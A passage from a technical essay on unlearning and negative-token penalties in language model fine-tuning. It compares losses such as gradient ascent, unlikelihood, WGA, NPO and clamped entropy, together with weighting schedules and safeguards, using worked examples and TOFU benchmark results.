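| Loss on negative tokens | keeps rising far beyond the reference model's loss on the same tokens |
| Loss on good text held out of training | rises, or stays above that of a run with λ = 0 |
| Entropy of the predictions | falls while the held-out loss rises |
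| Weight updates, and gradients before clipping | keep growing instead of levelling off |
| KL divergence from the original model on general text | grows faster and faster |
| Sample answers | contain repeated symbols or phrases |

The first sign that the penalty is too strong is that the fine-tuned model's average loss on the negative tokens is far above the reference model's. Active forgetting already requires the reference model, which didn't train on the responses it scores, so it plays a similar role to the model in the TOFU experiments that never saw the forgotten authors. If the reference model's loss is 3 and the fine-tuned model's has reached 15, the penalty has gone far beyond removing what the model learned from those tokens. A high loss on them isn't harmful in itself, so this sign is mainly a reason to check the others.

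Held-out loss is the most direct measure of damage to the rest of the model. It should be measured on general text as well as text from the fine-tuning task, because a model can do well on the task while losing other abilities. Benchmark accuracy is less sensitive. Jang and colleagues' smallest model lost only a few points of average accuracy, but *Stable Forgetting* reports that its perplexity on general text rose from 17.8 to 577.8.

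Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. In the four-token example, it falls from 0.93 to 0.14 in five steps. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowers entropy, because the model becomes more certain as it learns, so a fall alone does not show that the penalty is too strong. The held-out loss shows whether the certainty is justified. If B were the right token in the example, the loss on B would rise from 1.20 to 3.66 over the same five steps.

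Multiple-choice tests can make a collapsed model look cautious. *Unlearners Can Lie* added the option "I don't know" to questions about forgotten knowledge, and some models trained with gradient ascent chose it very often, although they could answer few questions about anything else. When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate dropped towards chance, because the models had been choosing a position on the list regardless of what the option there said.

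## Which loss functions keep the penalty within bounds?

The subtracted loss causes much of its harm after a token is already unlikely, because it keeps lowering the token's probability at almost full strength. Researchers have therefore designed penalties that weaken as a token becomes less likely. These penalties differ in which tokens they penalize most strongly and in how they affect the other candidate tokens at the same position.

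### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A paper that calls a penalty "bounded" or "stable" may mean that the loss has a lower limit, that its gradient has a maximum size, that the push on the penalised token shrinks towards zero as the token's probability p does, or that the weights eventually stop changing. A loss can have some of these properties without the others.

Suppose the penalty is some function f(p) that rises with p, and f′(p) is its slope. Gradient descent then lowers the token's logit with a push of

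push = f′(p) × p × (1 − p),

and raises the logit of every other token k by f′(p) × p × p_k. The upward pushes add up to the downward one, because the other probabilities sum to 1 − p. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) derives the same expression, with the signs reversed, for losses that teach a token.

The subtracted loss pushes the token down with a force of 1 − p, which never exceeds 1 even though the loss has no lower limit. The log-odds loss is an even clearer case. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) shows that the log-odds loss's gradient on the logits has a maximum size that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Subtracting this loss would push the token down with a force of exactly 1 at every probability, so the push would never stop.

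For a loss to have a lower limit, its push on the token must fade fast enough to keep the loss above that limit. But training can approach the limit indefinitely without reaching it. For example, the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), reaches its limit of zero only when the token's probability p is zero, and the softmax gives a token zero probability only if its logit is infinitely far below another one.

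In the earlier example of two equally likely tokens, the subtracted loss opened a gap of 999 between their logits in 5,000 steps. With the unlikelihood loss, the gap is 6.9 after 5,000 steps and 9.2 after 50,000. Once the penalised token is rare, its probability is about e^(−gap), and so is the gradient on its logit. The gap therefore keeps growing, but logarithmically rather than linearly, and each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds only about 2.3. Ordinary training drifts in the same way. With two tokens, penalising one through the unlikelihood loss is exactly the same as training on the other with the ordinary loss.

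This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. If the gradients from every part of the loss shrink together, Adam's rescaling can keep the logits moving at a steady rate for a long time, though the positive tokens in active forgetting make this less likely.

To stop the weights completely, a loss needs a push that becomes exactly zero, or an opposing push that balances it.

### The unlikelihood loss

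The slope of −log(1 − p) is 1/(1 − p), and multiplying it by the softmax derivative p(1 − p) gives a downward push of p on the penalised token's logit. This push is close to 1 when the model is almost sure to produce the token and shrinks towards 0 as the token becomes less likely. The loss pushes up the logit of each other token k by p × p_k/(1 − p), which is p times that token's share of the remaining probability.

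Positive tokens can always hold this penalty in balance. In the earlier example with eight positive occurrences of token A, and one positive and three negative occurrences of token B, the best probability for B under the unlikelihood loss is

1 / (9 + 3λ).

With the unlikelihood loss, each penalised occurrence of B counts as λ extra occurrences of A. B's probability falls from 11.1% to 10.3% at λ = 0.25 and to 9.5% at λ = 0.5. The subtracted loss lowered it to 3.0% at λ = 0.25 and had no minimum at λ = 0.5. Reaching 3.0% with the unlikelihood loss would take λ = 8, so developers who switch from one loss to the other can't keep the same λ.

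### Does the unlikelihood loss explode?

Two papers from 2026 warn that it does. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, use the unlikelihood loss to penalise wrong solutions that the model considers likely. Their appendix correctly gives the push on the penalised token as p. For any other token j it gives a gradient of

−p_j × p/(1 − p),

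and it then concentrates on the fraction. At p = 0.99 the fraction is 99, and it tends to infinity as p approaches 1. With a penalty weight of 1, they argue, these "exploded gradients" would lead to catastrophic forgetting or divergence, so they recommend a small weight such as 0.0001.

The fraction is always multiplied by p_j, however, which keeps the gradient bounded. At p = 0.99, all the other tokens together have a probability of 0.01, so p_j is at most 0.01 and the gradient on token j is at most 0.99. At any p, the gradients on the other tokens add up to p.

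Their comparison with ordinary training is partly right. Ordinary training would push the same token with a force of 0.01 if it were a positive one, and the penalty's 0.99 is 99 times as much. Mu and colleagues select the lowest-perplexity wrong solutions, so most tokens in these are presumably words and symbols that the model predicts with near certainty. The penalty pushes on them at almost full strength, although few of them caused the error. This is a good reason for a small weight, but not for 0.0001 in particular.

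In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) also write about gradient explosions on confident tokens such as punctuation. But in their appendix they derive a push of G × p, where p is the token's probability and G is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how suspicious the token is, so the push cannot exceed 1. They make a better objection there, that the largest pushes go to function words and punctuation. They pass the loss through a sigmoid function so that the push also fades at high probabilities.

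The unlikelihood loss, unlike its gradient, grows without limit as p approaches 1. It is 4.6 at p = 0.99 and 13.8 at p = 0.999999. This is harmless in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it a problem. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that in single precision, 1 − p becomes exactly zero once p exceeds about 0.9999999. The loss is then infinite. A program that computes the gradient in stages multiplies 1/(1 − p) by 1 − p, which is now infinity times zero, and the undefined result can spread to every weight in the model. In that paper's experiments, the rounding affected 30 to 40% of tokens, many of them chat formatting or programming syntax. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format often used in training, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1.

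*Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026), whose loss contains a similar term, computes it in single precision and keeps the probability between 0.000001 and 0.999999. This prevents the failure, but an ordinary clamp has zero gradient outside its range, so tokens with a probability above 0.999999 would get no gradient from the term. Another way is to compute the unlikelihood loss without subtracting the probability from 1. The loss equals log(sum of e^z over all tokens) − log(sum of e^z over all tokens except the penalised one), and a program can compute both terms accurately from the logits.

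### Weighting the subtracted loss by confidence

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which keeps the subtracted loss but multiplies it for each token by p^α, where p is the probability the model gives the token and α (alpha) is a positive number. The gradient of log p with respect to the model's parameters is 1/p times the gradient of p. The factor 1/p becomes huge as a token becomes unlikely, and they consider this the main cause of excessive unlearning. Multiplying the loss by p, which is the case α = 1, cancels the factor.

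This factor can be misleading in the same way as p/(1 − p). When the token is unlikely, the gradient of p shrinks in proportion to p, so the product of the factor and the gradient levels off at a push of 1. The WGA weight p^α is still useful because it makes the push fade as p approaches 0. The weighted push is p^α × (1 − p), or p(1 − p) when α is 1, the same as if training minimised the probability p itself.

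The program has to treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. If it differentiates the whole product p × log p instead, the penalty makes the token more likely once p is below 0.37. With α = 5, this happens below 0.82.

Wang and colleagues tuned the exponent and chose 5 for forgetting 1% or 5% of the TOFU authors and 7 for forgetting 10%. At these values, WGA has almost no effect on tokens that aren't already likely. In the two-token example with α = 5, the penalised token still has a probability of 0.34 after 500 steps and 0.20 after 5,000, compared with 0.01 and 0.001 under the unlikelihood loss. Wang and colleagues describe this as a kind of early stopping. It may be enough for memorised answers, which start with probabilities near 1.

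### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues derived negative preference optimisation (NPO) from DPO by dropping the preferred answer and keeping only the rejected one. Let r be the probability of the whole answer under the current model divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

where β (beta) controls how soon the push fades. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is that of the subtracted loss multiplied by

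2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r is 1, so this weight is also 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely than it was at the start, the weight falls towards zero. If β is close to zero, the weight stays near 1 for much longer, and in the limit NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance NPO moves the logits lies between two logarithmic curves in the number of steps, for the same simple classifier in which they proved that gradient ascent diverges linearly. The lower curve also keeps rising, so the model's parameters never converge. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) finds that the weight NPO gives each answer is mostly close to 1 throughout the first epoch, however hard or easy the answer is to forget, and that the model may lose much of its utility before the weights take effect.

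A single weight for the whole answer is also too coarse for noisy tokens. If each of 50 tokens becomes 10% less likely, r falls to 0.005, and with β = 0.5 the weight on every token drops to 13% of its starting value, although no token has changed much. Wang and colleagues therefore computed a separate weight for each token from the ratio of its current probability to its original one.

Token-level NPO depends on a token's current probability relative to its starting probability, while the unlikelihood loss and WGA depend only on the current probability. For example, "Sydney" starts at 0.20, and token-level NPO first pushes it down with a force of 0.80, the same as the subtracted loss. With β = 4, the value Wang and colleagues used for the smaller forgetting tasks, the push falls to 0.11 when the probability has halved and to 0.0002 when it has reached 0.02.

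### The inverted hinge loss

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, wanted the probability taken from a penalised token to go to a plausible replacement. They object that gradient ascent raises the logits of all other tokens in a large vocabulary. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because most of that upward push already goes to likely tokens. Their inverted hinge loss is

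1 + p − p*,

where p* is the probability of the strongest rival. It always lies between 0 and 2, and its push on the penalised token is p × (1 − p + p*).

The loss raises the rival's logit with a force of p* × (1 − p* + p), which doesn't vanish when the penalised token's probability, p, falls to zero. Suppose "Sydney" is already negligible and the model gives "Canberra" 0.70, "Melbourne" 0.20 and "Perth" 0.10. The loss still raises the logit of "Canberra" with a force of 0.21 and lowers those of "Melbourne" and "Perth" with forces of 0.14 and 0.07. It keeps moving probability to the most probable remaining token, whether or not that token is correct, until it has all the probability. The loss has a lower limit, but it retains much of the squeezing effect that makes the subtracted loss harmful.

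The table compares how strongly each loss pushes on the penalised token. For token-level NPO, β is 1 and the token's starting probability is 0.99. For the inverted hinge, one other token has all the remaining probability.

| Loss | Push | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted loss | 1 − p | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| Unlikelihood loss | p | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
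| WGA, α = 1 | p(1 − p) | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.001 |
| WGA, α = 5 | p⁵(1 − p) | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Token-level NPO | weight × (1 − p) | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0.165 | 0.002 |
| Inverted hinge | p(1 − p + p*) | 0.020 | 0.500 | 0.180 | 0.002 |

Only the unlikelihood loss pushes hard on a token that the model is almost certain to produce. This suits a habit such as endless repetition, where the model is very confident in the tokens it needs to stop repeating. It suits training data with tokens marked as noisy less well, because the marked tokens that the model predicts confidently are often punctuation and grammatical tokens marked by mistake.

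The choice of loss also affects which negative tokens get most of the penalty. In the Australian example, the four tokens had probabilities of 0.05 ("Great"), 0.80 ("question"), 0.90 (the exclamation mark) and 0.20 ("Sydney"). "Sydney" gets 39% of the total push under the subtracted loss and 35% under WGA with α = 1, but only 10% under the unlikelihood loss and 0.2% under WGA with α = 5. The settings that work best for erasing memorised text would put almost the whole penalty on "question!" and barely penalise the false statement.

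### Clamped entropy and label smoothing

Clamped entropy is the one penalty here whose push becomes exactly zero. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, raise the entropy of the model's prediction at each position in the text to be forgotten, and stop once it is high enough. If H is the entropy and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the loss at one position is

max(0, τ × log V − H),

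where τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1 and log V is the highest entropy possible. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and τ = 0.5, the loss would reach zero when the prediction is as uncertain as an even choice among about 360 tokens. From then on the position contributes no gradient, unless training on other text makes the model more certain there again.

Below the threshold, the gradient on the logit of token k is p_k × (log p_k + H). This doesn't depend on which token is in the training text, so clamped entropy lowers the most likely tokens and raises the rest. When a model has memorised an answer, the most likely token is the one to forget, and the loss works as intended. But a noisy token is often not the most likely one. Suppose the training text wrongly contains "Sydney" where the right answer is "Canberra", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.60, "Sydney" 0.20 and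 twenty other tokens 0.01 each. The entropy is 1.55, and the gradient on the logit of "Canberra" is 0.62. The loss would therefore push "Canberra" down and "Sydney" slightly up, making the model forget the right answer.

The method could still be useful if developers used only its clamp. A program can drop any penalty on a token once the token's probability falls below a chosen level, so even the subtracted loss has a lower limit.

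*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* instead pairs each text to forget with K − 1 safe ones. These are similar texts from the data to keep, harmless texts written by another model, or replies such as "I don't know". A smoothing rate r (unrelated to the ratio in NPO) sets the weight of each text, where a negative weight means forgetting and a positive one means learning. The text to forget gets −(1 − r(K − 1)/K), and each safe text gets −r/K. With K = 4 and r = −4, for example, the text to forget gets −4 and each of the three safe texts gets +1. A positive r makes the model forget the safe texts as well.

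The weights always add up to −1, and the weight on the bad text is always negative because r can't exceed 1. Therefore, no smoothing rate gives this loss a lower bound. The safe texts can turn the update in a better direction, as positive tokens do in active forgetting, but the push away from the bad text doesn't weaken.

The reported gains varied by model. When the task was to forget 1% of the TOFU authors, a smoothing rate of −4 raised the forget quality of a 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model from 0.05 to 0.40, while the overlap between its answers and the correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.64 to 0.59. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, no smoothing rate improved on plain ascent's forget quality of 0.007. These runs are a weak test of stability, because plain ascent did little damage on the 1% task.

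### Comparisons on the same benchmark

Wang and colleagues compare the weighted losses most directly. They used TOFU and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, trained for five epochs, and added a KL divergence term to every method to keep the model's predictions on other data close to the original ones. In the table, "retained" and "forgotten" are scores for how much the model still knows about the authors it should remember and the authors it should forget.

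| Loss | Retained, 5% task | Forgotten, 5% task | Utility, 5% task | Retained, 10% task | Forgotten, 10% task | Utility, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Subtracted loss | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Token-level NPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
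| WGA | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.62 |

The subtracted loss destroyed the model despite the added term. Weighting each token separately clearly beat using one weight for the whole answer, which is encouraging for methods that mark individual tokens. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) also cites evidence that WGA is more effective than NPO's weighting, though it argues that both leave "spurious unlearning", where the knowledge only seems to be gone. Even with the best losses, the model forgot much of what it knew about the retained authors, and the utility score barely reflects this.

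Forget quality ranks the methods differently. On the 5% task, NPO came closest to a model that had never seen the forgotten authors, WGA did worse, and token-level NPO scored no better than the model before unlearning. None of them reached 0.05, the threshold Zhang and colleagues use for meaningful forgetting. Zhang and colleagues had passed it on both tasks using NPO with a retain loss, but they trained for ten epochs and took each method's best epoch. The two papers also have different aims. Wang and colleagues tuned their methods to remove as much of the knowledge as possible, whereas a model's forget quality falls if it removes too much. Active forgetting has a slightly different aim from either, and the scores for retained knowledge and utility are more relevant to it.

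In tests of clamped entropy, a lower limit on the loss did not always give better results. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combined utility and forgetting into one score between 0 and 1, and compared BLADE, which uses the clamp, with PDU, which has no lower limit but adjusts the weight of the retain loss during training. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, BLADE scored at least 0.80 on all three TOFU tasks, while PDU scored 0.69, 0.74 and 0.80. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PDU scored higher on the 5% task (0.843 to 0.842) and the 10% task (0.857 to 0.836). When the text to forget was the Harry Potter books, BLADE scored 0.82 and PDU 0.60, because PDU lost much of the knowledge it should have kept. BLADE also adjusts its retain weight and repairs the retained knowledge before every forgetting step, so its scores reflect much more than the clamp.

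All these comparisons involve text that the model had memorised. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, come closer to the setting of noisy tokens by applying gradient ascent, WGA and NPO only to the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge. They report better forgetting and utility than with penalties on whole answers, so the choice of tokens and the choice of loss seem to help separately. However, their task is to erase known facts, not to learn from flawed text.

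### Does a fading push leave the content easy to relearn?

The main objection to a fading push is that the forgetting may not last. In the relearning test described earlier, training on 20 of the forgotten examples brought back a substantial part of the rest with all 14 methods. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* explains this through losses it calls token-saturating, whose push vanishes as p falls to zero. Once the push has faded, the retain loss largely determines where the model settles. Because the data to keep resemble the data to forget, the retain loss also keeps up the probability of the correct answers, and a little further training brings them back.

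The measurements fit this account. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, the correct token scored higher relative to its strongest competitor than it did in a model that had never seen the data. But four of the 14 methods don't have a fading push, and they gave the same result in every case except one, where the model had collapsed. A fading push can therefore be only part of the explanation, and the paper treats it as one mechanism among several.

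Its remedy is an extra penalty with a target. Let m be the log-probability of the penalised token minus that of the most likely alternative, and let m_ref be the same difference in a reference model trained without the data to forget. The penalty's push on m is close to 1 while m is well above m_ref and fades once m is below it. The push therefore depends on the distance to the target, not on p. Adding this penalty cut the average overlap with the forgotten answers after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18. The main drawback was some loss of utility on the retained data. The penalty also pushed m far past the target, to an average of 30.8 below m_ref on the 10% task with the smallest model. A gap of that size between two logits makes one token about 10¹³ times less likely than the other.

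The objection is much weaker when the goal is cleaner learning. Nobody is trying to extract "Sydney" from the model, and anyone who fine-tunes it on text that calls Sydney the capital will teach it the error regardless of any earlier penalty. The developer needs the wrong token to be less likely than the right one, not almost impossible. A noisy token that appears once in a single epoch also leaves much less to relearn than a memorised TOFU answer. The objection matters more when the negative tokens are dangerous instructions and the weights will be public, or when a later stage of training will use data with the same errors.

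In active forgetting, a target could also limit the harm done by wrongly marking tokens as negative. The method already has a reference model, so a program could penalise a negative token only while its probability is above the one the reference model gives it. In the earlier example, the reference model gave "Sydney" 0.15, so the penalty would lower its probability from 0.20 to about that level and stop. "Australia", wrongly marked as negative, would fall only from 0.95 to 0.94, and "of" would get no penalty because it is already below its target. However, a penalty this mild might give up part of the gain that Taheri and colleagues got from a stronger one.

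## How should the weight of the penalty be set, and what else limits the damage?

Whichever loss a developer chooses, its effect depends on the penalty's weight, λ, and the same λ can penalize mildly in one data set and severely in another. Developers can also limit the damage, for example by stopping the penalty once the loss on the noisy tokens reaches a chosen value, protecting the good tokens, or keeping the model's parameters close to their starting values.

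### What λ means for a single token

Active forgetting averages the loss separately over positive and negative tokens. If ρ is the share of positive tokens, one negative token therefore counts

λρ / (1 − ρ)

times as much as one positive token. With ρ = 0.7 and λ = 0.25, the ratio is 0.58. The table keeps λ at 0.25 and changes only ρ.

| Share of positive tokens, ρ | Weight of a negative token relative to a positive one |
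|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 24.75 |

At ρ = 0.8, one of the best settings according to Taheri and colleagues, a negative token weighs as much as a positive one by the end of the run. If a developer cleans the data until only 1% of the tokens are negative but doesn't change λ, each negative token weighs almost 25 times as much as a positive one. Forgetting did badly at ρ = 0.4, but the penalty on each negative token was lighter there than at 0.7, so too much weight per token is unlikely to have caused the poor result.

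If the program computes the two means on each mini-batch, the weight of each negative token also changes from step to step. Each one gets a weight of λ/2 in a batch with two negative tokens and λ/200 in a batch with two hundred. Dividing both sums by the total number of response tokens removes this variation, and λ is then the weight of a negative token relative to a positive one.

Even the weight per token doesn't fully determine the strength of the penalty, because the push on a token's logit also depends on the token's probability. In the Australian example, the average push is 0.18 for the six positive tokens and 0.51 for the four negative ones, which have lower probabilities under the model. With λ = 0.25, the average push from the penalty is about 70% of the average push from learning the positive tokens. Above λ = 0.36, the penalty's push would be the larger of the two.

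### A rising λ with a falling learning rate

Suppose λ rises linearly from 0 to 0.25 while the learning rate falls linearly from η to zero, ignoring the short warm-up at the start. When a fraction s of the run is over, the penalty's step size is

0.25s × η(1 − s).

The penalty's step size is largest halfway through the run, at η/16, and averages η/24 over the whole run. A constant λ gives an average step size of λη/2, so the constant with the same total penalty is 1/12, or about 0.083.

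Taheri and colleagues compared their rising λ with the best constant they found, 0.0001, which gives a total penalty more than 800 times smaller. They report trying a wide range of constants but give scores only for the best one. If they tried 0.083, which would give about the same total penalty as the rising λ, then the timing of the penalty matters a lot. Otherwise, they compared a substantial penalty with a negligible one, and we can learn little about timing from the result.

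The learning rate multiplies the whole objective, so lowering it shrinks learning and forgetting equally, and a constant λ keeps the balance between them. Raising λ to offset the falling learning rate therefore shifts that balance towards forgetting late in the run.

A fair comparison would use the same data, marks and ρ, and match the total penalty. These three schedules do so:

| λ during the run | Share of the penalty in the first tenth | Share in the first half | Largest step size |
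|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 0.25 | 3% | 50% | 0.063η |
| Stays at 0.083 | 19% | 75% | 0.083η |
| Falls from 0.125 to 0 | 27% | 88% | 0.125η |

If applying the penalty early causes the harm, the rising schedule should do best and the falling one worst. The match is exact only for plain gradient descent. With AdamW, which Taheri and colleagues used, it would be safer to also compare models that reach the same loss on the negative tokens.

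Their runs with different values of t_max, the limit towards which λ rises, give better evidence about the size of the penalty. They combined each t_max with four values of t_min. The table averages these four runs because t_min barely changes the schedule, which makes them close to repeats. All runs use the 3-billion-parameter model with ρ = 0.7.

| t_max | Constant λ with the same total | Average of five benchmarks | TruthfulQA | ASDiv (arithmetic) |
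|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.050 | 51.4 | 49.9 | 51.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 52.1 | 50.3 | 50.1 |
| 0.35 | 0.117 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 48.9 |
| 0.45 | 0.150 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 48.5 |

Tripling the penalty changes the average score by less than a point, and every setting scores higher than ignoring the same tokens (48.4). Within this range, the exact value of λ seems to have little effect on the average, but it affects individual abilities more. As the penalty grows, the arithmetic score falls by 2.7 points while the truthfulness score tends to rise. A developer who cares about one ability should tune λ on that ability, because it can decline without much change in the average.

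### Stopping the penalty at a chosen loss

The simplest extra limit is a ceiling on the loss of each negative token. The penalty becomes

−λ × min(token loss, ceiling),

and its gradient is zero once the loss is above the ceiling. A ceiling of 3 stops the penalty when the token's probability falls to 5%, and a ceiling of 5 stops it at 0.7%.

A ceiling can also give the loss a minimum that it would otherwise lack. In the earlier example, token B occurred once as a positive token and three times as a negative one, and with λ = 0.5 its probability kept falling indefinitely. With a ceiling of 3, the penalty outweighs the positive term until B's probability falls to 5%. Below that, only the positive occurrence affects B and raises its probability again, so it stays near 5%.

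The ceiling should apply to each token's loss rather than to the mean, because a mean can hide one large loss. Four tokens with a mean loss of 3 could each have a loss of 3, or three could be near 0 and one near 12. Once a token reaches the ceiling, the penalty stops raising its loss directly, but training on similar tokens can still raise it further.

I know of no test of this ceiling on noisy tokens, but there is indirect evidence from clamped entropy, which also stops at a threshold. When Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed the clamp from BLADE in their Harry Potter test, the score for retained knowledge fell modestly, from 0.66 to 0.60. The comparison uses a single run of each version.

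Flooding goes further and reverses the gradient. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed it for ordinary training, to stop a network from driving its training loss to zero and becoming overconfident. If J is the training loss and b the chosen flood level, the new loss is

|J − b| + b.

Training lowers J as usual while J is above b, but reverses the gradient when J falls below b, so the loss rises again and hovers around b. The change takes one line of code. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the loss on new images fell again after flooding began. Ishida and colleagues relate the method to Kiryo and colleagues' correction, which also reverses the gradient, but does so to repair an estimate that has gone negative when it never should.

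Applying flooding to the combined objective of active forgetting would not prevent a collapse, because it controls only the difference between the two terms. In the Australian example with λ = 0.1, the mean losses of 0.216 and 1.233 give an objective of 0.093. Mean losses of 2.216 and 21.233 would give the same objective, even though the model would be ruined.

A mirrored version, applied to the mean loss L of the negative tokens alone, is more promising. The penalty would be

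λ × (|L − target| − target).

When L is below the target, this is the same as the subtracted loss. When L is above it, the model trains on the negative tokens in the ordinary way until L comes back down. This corrects an overshoot, which a ceiling does not, but it does so by training the model on the noisy tokens. With a ceiling, the worst outcome is that the loss stays too high.

Applying flooding to each mini-batch separately can reverse the gradient when it shouldn't. Ishida and colleagues show that this procedure minimises an upper bound on the flooded loss of the full data. Suppose b = 0.2 and two batches have losses of 0.1 and 0.5. Their average, 0.3, is above b, so training should proceed as normal, but flooding reverses the gradient on the first batch. Such false reversals could be common for a penalty on scattered noisy tokens, whose number and difficulty vary between batches. Using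 a running average of L would reduce them.

### Protecting the good tokens at each step

A fixed λ takes no account of how large the two gradients are. Let g₊ be the gradient of the loss on the positive tokens and g₋ that on the negative ones, and let cos be the cosine of the angle between them. A small step on the combined objective raises the loss on the positive tokens whenever

λ × |g₋| × cos > |g₊|.

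If the negative gradient is 100 times as large as the positive one and the cosine is 0.1, any λ above 0.1 does harm.

Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, avoid this by scaling both gradients to length 1. The update follows

g₊/|g₊| − g₋/|g₋|,

which amounts to resetting λ to |g₊|/|g₋| at every step. The overlap of this direction with g₊ is |g₊|(1 − cos), which is never negative, and its overlap with g₋ is never positive. A small enough step therefore lowers the loss on the good data and raises it on the bad data, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, in which case they cancel.

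How small a step must be depends on the curvature of the loss. Every ten steps, the program measures the loss on the good data at the current weights and a short distance forward and backward along the update. It fits a parabola through the three values and uses the learning rate at the parabola's lowest point. Bu and colleagues introduced this method because the outcome of unlearning changed substantially with the learning rate. On TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they report 40% higher utility than other methods at comparable forgetting.

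The guarantee covers one step, on the data used to compute the gradients. It doesn't limit the total change over many steps, and the loss on the forgotten data can keep rising because the penalty's gradient always has length 1. Bu and colleagues also show that any fixed weighting leads to a model that can't improve on one goal without getting worse on the other. That result assumes the combined loss has a minimum, but a combined loss with a subtracted term often has none. Adam's rescaling would also change the direction of the update, so the guarantee would no longer apply as stated.

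Giving the two terms equal length is probably too harsh for noisy tokens, where forgetting is only an aid to learning. A developer could multiply the second term by a factor below 1. The update's overlap with g₊ still can't be negative, so the good tokens stay protected, but the loss on the negative tokens may no longer rise at every step.

BLADE protects the good data with a budget. If r is the loss on the retained data minus the budget, the training loss is

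forget loss + μr + (k/2) × max(0, r)²,

where μ (mu) is a multiplier and k a fixed number. When the model exceeds the budget, μ rises by k × |r|. When it is within budget, μ falls by only a small fraction of that, so each violation leaves lasting extra protection. The program sets the budget as a multiple of the model's average retained loss at the start. Before each forgetting step, it also takes several ordinary steps on the retained data to repair earlier damage.

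Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed or replaced one part of the method at a time in the Harry Potter test. The first two columns show how much the model still knew of the text it was meant to forget and the text it was meant to keep. The combined score also counts verbatim recall.

| Version | Forgotten text | Retained text | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
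| No repair steps | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| All weights trained instead of LoRA | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| No constraint | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Subtracted loss, with constraint | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| NPO, with constraint | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

The constraint was essential, but it couldn't make the subtracted loss work. It takes effect only after the retained loss has risen, and by then an unbounded penalty may have done more damage than the next steps can undo. NPO kept as much knowledge as the full method, although Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count it as another catastrophic failure. NPO's combined score is low because the model could still recite the book almost word for word.

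In active forgetting, the budget could be the held-out loss of a run with λ = 0, plus a small allowance. Raising μ is then much like lowering λ whenever the loss on the good text exceeds that budget.

### Staying close to the starting model

Another common safeguard is to add a KL divergence term that keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's. This failed in Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues' *LUME* (2025), a benchmark of invented stories, invented biographies with personal details, and real biographies. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for ten epochs with the subtracted loss and a KL term lost both the material it should have forgotten and the material it should have kept, scoring zero on each. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell less than with plain ascent but more than with an ordinary retain loss. With the retain loss, scores on the retained material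 also collapsed at first, but then began to recover. *Stable Forgetting* likewise reports a utility of 0.00 for the KL method when a model had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors.

One reason is that the KL term usually covers only the text to keep, so it affects the penalised positions indirectly. Applying it to those positions too would help only partly. Let q be the penalised token's original probability and p its current probability, and let β and λ be the weights of the KL term and the penalty at that position. The KL divergence from the original to the current prediction contains −q × log p, which is the ordinary token loss with weight q. The token's total weight is therefore βq − λ, and by the rule for a single context, the loss has a minimum only if βq − λ is positive.

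With β = 1, the penalty on "Sydney" (q = 0.20) has a minimum if λ is below 0.20. At λ = 0.1, the token's probability settles at 0.11. For "Great" (q = 0.05), λ must be below 0.05. The KL term thus gives the least protection to tokens that were unlikely from the start, as many noisy tokens are. The reverse divergence, from the current prediction to the original, doesn't stop the penalty at all, because it stays finite as p goes to zero. For "Sydney", it rises to at most about 0.22 as p falls.

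In fine-tuning, a KL term has a further drawback, since it also holds the model back from learning the positive tokens.

*Stable Forgetting* limits the weights directly, through the sine function mentioned earlier. If W₀ are the frozen weights and A and B the LoRA matrices, the feedforward layers replace the usual W₀ + AB with

W₀ + sin(ω × AB),

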